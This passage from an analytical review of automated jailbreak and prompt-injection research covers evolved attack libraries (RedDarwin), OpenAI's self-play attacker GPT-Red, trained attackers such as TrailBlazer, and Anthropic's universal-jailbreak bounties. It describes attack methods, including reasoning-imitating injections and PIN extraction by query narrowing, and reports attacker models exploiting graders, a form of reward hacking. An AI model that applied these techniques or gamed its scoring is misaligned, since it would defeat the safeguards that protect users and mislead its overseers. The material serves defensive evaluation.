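Wen and colleagues chose the seven new tactics that had recovered the most goals and tested them on held-out goals, with one query per goal. They used each prompt unchanged on the model the tactic came from and on two models that had played no part in creating any of the seven, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2.

| Goals | Original target | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
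| Held-out, same goal set | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| 55 goals from JailbreakBench | 29.1% | 35.3% | 20.3% |

The average success rate fell by five to seven points on a different goal set, so the tactics were not just fitted to the goals that prompted them. Success varied widely between tactics. On the JailbreakBench goals, one tactic succeeded 70.9% of the time against GLM 5.2, and two others never succeeded.

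DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an easy target, so the higher rate on it isn't strong evidence of especially good transfer. The original 16 tactics had already succeeded on 98% of goals against it, with fewer than two queries per goal on average. Wen and colleagues don't report how the original tactics perform on the same held-out goals, so we can't tell whether the new ones were an improvement for these two models.

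### RedDarwin: attacks stored as programs

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the idea of a library from tactics that turn a goal into a prompt, as in JailbreakSkill, to whole attack programs. These programs can hold conversations, call other models and select the next step after a refusal. The library starts with 47 published attacks, and a coding agent then revises them, combines them in pairs or writes new ones.

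The agent tests every candidate on 50 AdvBench goals against four development targets. A candidate enters the library only if it has a higher average success rate than the attack it came from, a much stricter rule than JailbreakSkill's. Of 72 candidates, 65 passed. Revision improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%.

Those rates come from the goals and targets that the agent used for development, so they're probably too high. For a fairer test, Ma and colleagues froze the library and ran its best attacks on 50 StrongREJECT goals, against the four development targets and three models that the agent had never attacked. Averaging their results for each group of targets separates the effect of new goals from that of new targets:

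| Attacks | Development goals and targets | New goals, development targets | New goals, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5 published attacks | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Best 11 evolved attacks | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

The evolved attacks kept a clear lead over the published attacks on the new models, 64.6% to 37.5%. They lost only 7 points when the goals changed, but another 20 when the targets changed. The published attacks lost only 2 points when the targets changed, so the new targets were not much harder in general. The agent seems to have fitted its attacks more to the weaknesses of its four development targets than to particular goals.

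The evolved attacks' lead over the published ones also varied across new models. On MiniMax M3, they averaged 87% and the published ones 40%. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the evolved attacks had no advantage, averaging 45% against 46%. One evolved attack succeeded on 96.5% of goals in development but only 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### The same agent with and without a library

The test above runs each attack with fixed settings. Ma and colleagues also gave the library to two coding agents, Kimi-Code and Grok-Build, which could choose an attack, change its code and react to the target's replies. The same agents could also work on the same goals without a library, which allowed a direct comparison. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each agent had 20 goals and ten queries per goal.

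| Agent | Library | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code | None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Kimi-Code | 47 published attacks | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-Code | Published and evolved attacks | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Grok-Build | None | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Grok-Build | Published and evolved attacks | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Without a library, Kimi-Code could refine its prompts in response to refusals, but its last nine queries raised its total from four goals to only five. With the full library, it succeeded on 15. Even if it missed all five of those earlier goals when using the library, which is the least favourable case, a sign test gives p = 0.04. This is good evidence that the library helped, despite the small number of goals.

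The other differences are less certain. Grok-Build went from six goals to ten, which gives a p-value of at least 0.125. Kimi-Code's five extra goals from the evolved attacks give a p-value of at least 0.06. The evolved attacks had shown no advantage on Gemini when they ran with fixed settings, so if the five extra goals are not luck, the agent must have been adapting the stored attacks to Gemini. That would be refinement applied to a tactic from the library.

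Ma and colleagues then ran Kimi-Code with the full library on 50 goals against three models. With ten queries per goal, it succeeded on 100% of goals against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against the first two models, it did better with its first query than TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or JailbreakSkill did with all ten. It also found an average of 2.6 different working attacks per goal, from which a defender can learn more than from a single success.

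Some of that lead comes from the attacker, not the library. Kimi-Code is a strong agent that writes its own code, while JailbreakSkill relied on the small Qwen model for much of its rewriting. The result on GPT-5.6 Sol is also partly due to having its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, among the four development targets. The ten queries don't include the work of building the library. Testing one candidate once on 50 goals and four targets takes at least 200 target replies, so testing all 72 candidates took at least 14,400. The agent took about seven hours on average to develop each candidate.

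### A refinement loop can be a library entry

RedDarwin's 47 original attacks include PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. The library stores each attack as a program, including the rules for when to rewrite a prompt, which versions to keep and when to stop. An attacker that runs the stored TAP on a new goal still refines its prompts from scratch and discards them afterwards. But it can reuse the refinement procedure across goals, and the agent can improve that procedure as it would any other tactic.

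This makes the distinction between learning tactics and refining prompts less clear. If an attacker remembers which refinement procedures worked, it can get better at refining even if it discards everything it learns about wording.

| Stored loop | Original, development ASR | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| PAIR | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 13.5% | 2.5% |

The revised TAP also transferred more evenly than any other attack in the frozen library. Its success rate on the StrongREJECT goals was at least 66% on all seven targets, while each of the other 15 attacks in that test fell to 56% or lower on at least one. This may be because a loop that reacts to replies can adjust to an unfamiliar model, unlike a fixed way of presenting requests.

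Unequal query counts are another possible explanation. The transfer test fixed each attack's settings but did not give all attacks the same number of queries, and a tree search normally uses many more than an attack that sends one prompt. The revision may also have given TAP a better starting tactic, in which case the loop contributed less to the result. Running the original and revised loops with the same starting tactic and the same ten queries would show how much the procedure itself had improved.

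## GPT-Red: tactics trained into an attacker's weights

JailbreakSkill and RedDarwin keep their tactics in files that a separate model looks up and applies. An attacker can also train on many goals and store what it learns in its own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to attack its other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

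Most of the work concerns prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In an indirect injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a publisher might add a line to a book's description that tells a bookshop's assistant to recommend the book to every customer. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red got less training on refusal jailbreaks, which were one of several training environments. The results are therefore good evidence of how training affects an attacker, but weaker evidence about refusals.

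### The self-play loop

GPT-Red learned by self-play, with the attacker and a varied group of targets training against each other at the same time. Each round has seven steps.

1. The system picks a target, gives it an ordinary task such as a web search, and marks one place where the attacker may write. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the target to leak private data.
2. The attacker sees a little of the context, usually the user's last message and the original text at the marked place. It drafts an attack and tests it on the target, as often as its budget allows. After each test it gets feedback from a judge, and it can sometimes see everything the target did.
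3. The attacker submits one final attack, and the system discards the test runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules.
5. The target carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. The system works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of both models, making rewarded behaviour more likely.

The attacker learns in both ways in this loop. It uses the target's replies to refine one attack, but doesn't keep them after the round ends. The changes to its weights affect its attacks on every later goal.

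The tactics trained into an attacker's weights can include ways of refining prompts. In one environment the target had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by dividing the possible PINs into groups and narrowing them down query by query. GPT-Red has to start a new search for each PIN, but the same method works for all of them.

Nobody can read tactics directly from a model's weights. JailbreakSkill's users can open its files and see which tactics have worked, but OpenAI has to run GPT-Red and study the attacks it produces. Training the attacker is also very expensive, though OpenAI can spread the cost over every model it tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use the skills it learned.

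### Rewards and validity checks

The attacker earns a reward if its final attack is valid and achieves the goal. An invalid attack earns nothing. The target earns a reward if it resists the attack and still completes the original task, so it can't earn it by refusing to do anything.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider might be able to do. It can change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the developer's instructions. Some environments also limit the format and length of the attack. Without these rules, the attacker could earn rewards by rewriting the bookshop's whole database, which would teach it nothing about fooling the assistant.

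For refusal jailbreaks, the attacker tries to steer an ordinary conversation towards help that the target should refuse, in one message or over several turns. A judge scores how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the target tries to lower it. Two filters reject attacks that would earn the reward too cheaply:

- attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation
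- attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user

The first filter rules out empty successes like those that Nguyen and colleagues found for a translation attack.

Wallace and colleagues consider their checks highly effective, but some of their attackers still learned to exploit the scoring. In one case, the target's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although the target had arguably done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company later revised these environments to remove such ambiguities.

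### Sequential and independent queries

Wallace and colleagues compared sequential with independent attempts at direct prompt injection, a control that PAIR's jailbreak evaluation lacked. The attacker was an internal model without refusal training, and they kept its weights fixed. In one condition, it queried the target N times in sequence and could learn from each result. In the other, it made N independent attempts, a version of Best-of-N in which a model writes every prompt.

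The success rate rose with N in both conditions, but sequential queries did better at the same budget, and their advantage was largest at high budgets. Both conditions had the same number of chances to succeed by luck, so the difference comes from refinement. This gain may be larger than PAIR's because this attacker could get much richer feedback than a score and could write programs to generate variations.

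Training added to that gain. In a test on indirect injections, GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. It also tended to make more queries.

*TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on refusal jailbreaks for a much smaller trained attacker, a neural network that chooses among five ways of rewriting a prompt, such as shortening or rephrasing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo carries out the rewriting. An earlier system, RLbreaker, based each choice on the current prompt alone. TrailBlazer's network also uses its recent attempts at the same goal, including whether the target refused, the length of the reply and the reward earned. The full version learns to give more weight to the attempts most relevant to the current prompt.

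Yoon and colleagues trained the network on 364 AdvBench goals and tested it on the other 156, with up to 50 queries per goal.

| What the network sees | ASR, Llama 3.2 11B | ASR, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt only (RLbreaker) | 37.2% | 4.5% |
| Recent attempts as well | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| Recent attempts, weighted by relevance | 95.5% | 85.3% |

All three versions keep their trained weights from one goal to the next, so these gains come from memory within a goal. When the goal changes, TrailBlazer discards its record of attempts but keeps the weights trained to use one. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so HarmBench is a better check. On HarmBench, the network succeeded on 91% of 159 goals against Llama 3.2 without further training. Against gpt-oss-20b it succeeded on 54%, well below its AdvBench result, though RLbreaker succeeded on only 5%.

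### Collapse onto a few tactics

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker repeat what has earned rewards, so it can lead to the same strategy collapse that STAR was built to avoid. Training the target at the same time should help, because the attacker has to find a new tactic once the target learns to resist its usual one. Wallace and colleagues saw this cycle, with the attacker's success rate dipping each time the target learned to resist its current approach. Some of the more complex attacks appeared only late in training. Later versions of the attacker were also better against almost all versions of the target, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its old tactics. When they trained only the attacker, it learned mainly to beat that one target and was more likely to collapse onto a few tactics.

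In preliminary self-play runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many targets, each robust to different attacks, so that it had to probe each target for weaknesses.

To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they interpret as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor them to the target model.

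That is plausible, but poor transfer alone doesn't prove it. TAP uses an untrained attacker, yet most of the prompts it found against GPT-4 Turbo also failed on Claude 3 Opus. Any search that tests its prompts on one model tends to find some that work only on that model. Running an untrained attacker against the same nine models would show how much of the tailoring came from training.

Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's variety by reading its attacks. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured variety in a smaller trained attacker that targets refusals. Their attacker, the open model Gemma 3 27B, reads a description of a harm category and writes thousands of prompts without feedback. A prompt counts as successful only if all five replies to it are unsafe. They then train the attacker on pairs of its own prompts, one successful and one not, to prefer the successful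 one. Everything the attacker learns is stored in its weights, and it does not refine its prompts.

They tried several ways of choosing 2,000 successful prompts per category for training. The success rates here are the share of prompts that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 14 categories of harm.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct topics per 1,000 successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
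| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on a uniform sample | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained after removing the most similar third | 54.9% | 216 |
| Trained after removing the most similar 60% | 52.5% | 346 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced variety. Removing similar examples before training nearly doubled the number of topics compared with the uniform sample, and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. So a developer can limit the loss of topic variety by choosing which examples to train on. But prompts on different topics can still use the same tactic, and counting topics doesn't detect this.

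Hu and colleagues also tested whether the skill generalized by training the attacker on nine categories and testing it on the other five, for which it had seen no successful prompts. Training raised the success rate two- to fourfold on both groups. With more than 3,000 examples per category, however, results on the five new categories got worse, which suggests that the attacker had begun to overfit to tactics that suited the nine training categories.

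### New tasks and new targets

The most direct test of what GPT-Red learned from earlier goals used ten tasks it had not trained on. In each, the attacker had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data. The attacker could work through the tasks in any order and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red three times and compared it with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions.

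GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Both could keep lessons from earlier tasks, and GPT-Red had started out as GPT-5.5, so its advantage on the hard tasks must have come from its training. Neither attacker was tested without those lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped. The test was also narrow, because all ten tasks involved the same target and the same kind of goal.

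GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, then used the attacks it had found on the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The finished attacks transferred from a copy of the target to the real one, which is a much smaller step than transferring to an unrelated model.

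TrailBlazer's results on unfamiliar targets were uneven. Each row shows the success rates of a network trained against one model and then used on all three:

| Trained against | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen3 14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.5% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 55.8% | 96.8% | 5.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.6% | 94.9% | 85.3% |

The Qwen column is not very informative, because RLbreaker also succeeds on about 90% of goals there. The networks trained on the other two models had little success against gpt-oss-20b, the most resistant model. Against Llama 3.2, the network trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 93.6% of goals, while the one trained on Qwen3 succeeded on 55.8%. An attacker may learn more general skills from a difficult target, which would support OpenAI's hope that more robust models will help it train stronger attackers. But one comparison between small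 models isn't enough to establish this, and the results could vary between training runs.

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. It used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, and attacks from earlier versions to train several previous models. In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, targets trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than targets trained against an attacker with fixed weights.

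They held back three kinds of material to test GPT-5.6:

- the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half
- one whole dataset from each area, such as web search
- everything to do with agentic coding

GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best. The first test rules out simple memorisation of prompts, but both halves came from the same attacker and probably shared many tactics. The coding test is more demanding because the model had not trained on any injections in that setting.

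Wallace and colleagues also reran a 2025 public prompt injection contest inside OpenAI. GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Repeated access to the target may explain part of that lead, since GPT-5.5 only matched the humans when it had to write an attack without access, but did much better with access. Against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%.

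The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found an attack, like the ASR used for jailbreaks, while the 4% is the average success rate over all attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 46% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁵). Successes probably cluster in the easier scenarios, so the true figure would be lower. GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than its predecessors, against which attacks succeeded more often on the same measure, but an attacker who keeps trying would succeed more than 4% of the time.

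Resistance to direct injections improved even more. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as part of its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

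GPT-Red did not train further against GPT-5.6 before these tests, so they were easier for GPT-5.6 than tests against an attacker that kept adapting. In a small-scale experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse the prompts that had worked, retrained the attacker against the improved model, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen only from 48.4% to 39.4%. OpenAI's training was far more extensive, so GPT-5.6 would probably resist a retrained attacker better than the Llama model did, but tests against a fixed attacker can't show how much better.

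The gains also didn't extend to refusals. In OpenAI's provisional results, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. This is not surprising, because the attacks GPT-Red supplied for GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections.

### Later models

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections, averaged over all queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

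An outside test found a smaller improvement, roughly threefold. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These results are better evidence of general robustness than OpenAI's internal figures because the attacks did not come from GPT-Red.

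Unlike GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra also became harder to jailbreak. OpenAI tested it with a fixed set of prompts that GPT-Red and other attackers had written against older models, and reports high refusal rates across the set. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. Comparisons with older models on this set are biased in GPT-6 Astra's favor, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat those older models. GPT-6 Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns, which OpenAI had kept out of training too. This is stronger evidence that its refusals became more robust in general, but OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once, so GPT-Red may not have caused the improvement.

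The improvement did not fully carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes as only a partial fix.

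## Anthropic's bounties for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI measures GPT-Red's results as rates, such as the share of attempts that succeed. For its most dangerous subjects, Anthropic has instead offered people money to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one attack that gets detailed answers to every question on a list. Anthropic pays most for a tactic that transfers to every goal in a domain, and less for one that works on only some of them.

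### Why one attack might be the main threat

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry about a person without scientific training who wants a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They argue that a novice would need reliable answers, because a novice can't check them, detailed answers, because general knowledge is not enough, and help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. A universal jailbreak provides all three, so it effectively removes the safeguards.

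An attacker who has to rework the prompt for every question needs more time and skill for each one, and each failed attempt is another chance to get caught. In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic points out that it could monitor for users who repeatedly set off its filters. PAIR can refine a prompt because a judge scores every reply, but a novice has no judge and could only test a technical answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult.

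A simple model shows how much the number of questions matters. If a project has N steps and the attacker has an independent chance p of getting a good answer for each, the chance of getting them all is

p^N

Sharma and colleagues set p at 60%, based on their most successful red teamer. With ten steps, that gives an attacker a 0.6% chance of getting through all of them. Their own version of the model also allows for partial information on the other 40% of steps. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when a process has many steps, but they call the model illustrative.

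The result depends heavily on retries. If the attacker gets three independent tries at each step and can recognise a good answer, the chance of success per step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 52%. These figures are probably too high, because the 60% already reflects many attempts and the remaining questions were the hard ones. Still, the case for the universal threshold assumes that novices can't tell good answers from bad ones and that developers notice repeated attempts.

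### The case against the threshold

When Anthropic published the test, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

The formula supports this objection when N is small. An attacker who already knows most of a process, or can find it elsewhere, may need only two answers. With a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting both without retries is 36%. Someone trained enough to judge the answers could refine a separate prompt for each, without needing a universal jailbreak. The threshold therefore fits a novice with a long project much better than a trained person with one or two gaps to fill.

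### One set of results, two verdicts

Suppose the bookshop tests its assistant on ten novels, and testers submit three attacks.

| Attack | Novels whose endings it reveals | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 4 to 8 | 5 of 10 |
| C | 9 and 10 | 2 of 10 |

Let y be 1 if attack a reveals the ending of novel q, and 0 if it doesn't. There are at least three ways to count the same results:

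- Any question answered: maxₐ max_q y = 1, so the assistant fails.
- Share of questions answered by at least one attack: (1/10) · Σ_q maxₐ y = 100%, so the assistant fails completely.
- All questions answered by one attack: maxₐ min_q y = 0, so the assistant passes.

The second count is the usual attack success rate, with all the attacks pooled. It lets the attacker switch tactics between novels, while the third count requires one attack to work on all of them. A bookshop that wants to protect every ending should use the first count. The third makes sense only if the endings are little use separately, or if switching attacks takes a lot of effort.

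### The first programme

Sharma and colleagues ran their first test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two added classifiers, one for users' messages and one that checked the model's reply as it appeared. They knew how the system was built and which ten questions they had to get answered.

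The programme graded answers in four steps.

1. A version of the model without safeguards answered each question.
2. A language model turned those answers into a rubric, a list of the key information that a useful answer would contain.
3. Another model scored each submitted answer against the rubric.
4. An answer counted as a success if it got at least half the average score of the answers from the model without safeguards.

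For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Rewards increased with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at the half-detail threshold, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

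At half detail, the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. Measured by the share of questions that at least one attack answered, the system therefore failed on 100%, as in the bookshop example. It did much better by a third measure. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the programme and scored the replies. Of these prompts, only 0.5% succeeded against the full system, compared with 14% against the model's refusal training alone.

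One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in how they had deployed the output classifier, and didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

Some of the counted successes, though, were probably worth little. Participants often exploited the grading, for example by getting answers so long that they matched many items on the rubric. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those of a model without safeguards.

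Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from this estimate, which may be too high because Anthropic calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours limits how easy they could have been to find. If discoveries occurred at a constant hourly rate, finding none in T hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/T. Here, that is about one discovery per 1,600 hours of similar effort. The limit applies only to people with the same skills and incentives, and the bounty gave them no reason to seek more than half the detail.

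The prototype was also too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation required. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts came from a fixed set, so people had not yet had a chance to adapt to the new version.

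### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, The Decoder (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic's Jan Leike, someone had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. So for a short time the system had failed by one test, because someone had got every answer, but passed by another, because no single attack had got them all.

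By the end, four participants or teams had passed every level. Anthropic judged one attack to be universal and another to be borderline. The borderline attack needed substantial changes for some questions, and parts of one answer had to be supplied. The other two winners did not meet the universal standard. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the smaller prize was for someone who used different jailbreaks on different levels. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners. The borderline case shows that what counts as a single attack is partly a matter of judgement, since most tactics need some rewording when the question changes.

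The demonstration involved 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The results are compatible with the system being as strong as the prototype, even though it may appear to have done worse. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, participants in the first programme would have had a 28% chance of finding none in their 4,720 hours.

Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and the company left its classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But real attackers have the advantage of not being limited to one week.

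### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues used the same basic method to test four systems, but with eight questions and larger rewards. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An answer still had to reach half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at that level to more than five of the eight questions.

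For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal attacks, lowered them for less general ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail. It also replaced four of the questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on.

| System | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost, relative to the first |
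|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Production version, with a detector inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The systems received very different amounts of testing, so it makes sense to divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, but the vulnerability counts are small. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all the systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer ones would occur about 4% of the time. This is fair evidence that the new design helped, although the questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed. The differences among the three newer systems are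 too small to distinguish from chance.

The results for universal jailbreaks are even less certain. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and one attack did the same with the second system. Cunningham and colleagues found no such attack on the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. But at the oldest system's rate of four per 695,000 queries, there would be a 32% chance of seeing none in 198,000 queries. The production version's clearest achievement is that it seems at least as robust as the oldest system while using a small fraction of the computing power.

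No attack in the bounty programme got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as a model without safeguards would. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence of what the best attackers can do.

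Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, which matters here because a novice can't spot mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult but harmless science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

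### Official estimates of effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for developers, reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts have found one for every system they tested, and these attacks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems now take longer to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known attack worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the figure is not an industry average.

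Protection also depends on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

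AISI's seven hours isn't directly comparable with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's programmes. Anthropic's totals include the time of participants who found nothing, while AISI counts the time its experts spent on a successful attack. The closest figures from the bounty programmes are the times that successful participants reported. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested took an average of 27 hours, and the one that beat its successor took 100 hours. AISI's experts are probably faster than most bounty hunters, and they may have been testing weaker systems.

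More recent figures are similar. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes how AISI's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In another test, on an unnamed system, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model complied. Such automation weakens the argument that reworking an attack for every question takes too much effort, as long as the developer doesn't notice the traffic.

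### Release decisions in 2026

In early 2025, Anthropic was preparing for models that might one day give novices serious help with making chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, was published in September. It concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, so only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Vetting lets legitimate researchers use the less restricted version without weakening the filters for everyone else.

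Strict filters still inconvenience ordinary users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Anthropic launched the previous version in June, said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, accepting that the filters would block some harmless uses. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak".

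Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic described them as equally robust. The drop alone can't confirm that claim, because either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one would block fewer requests.

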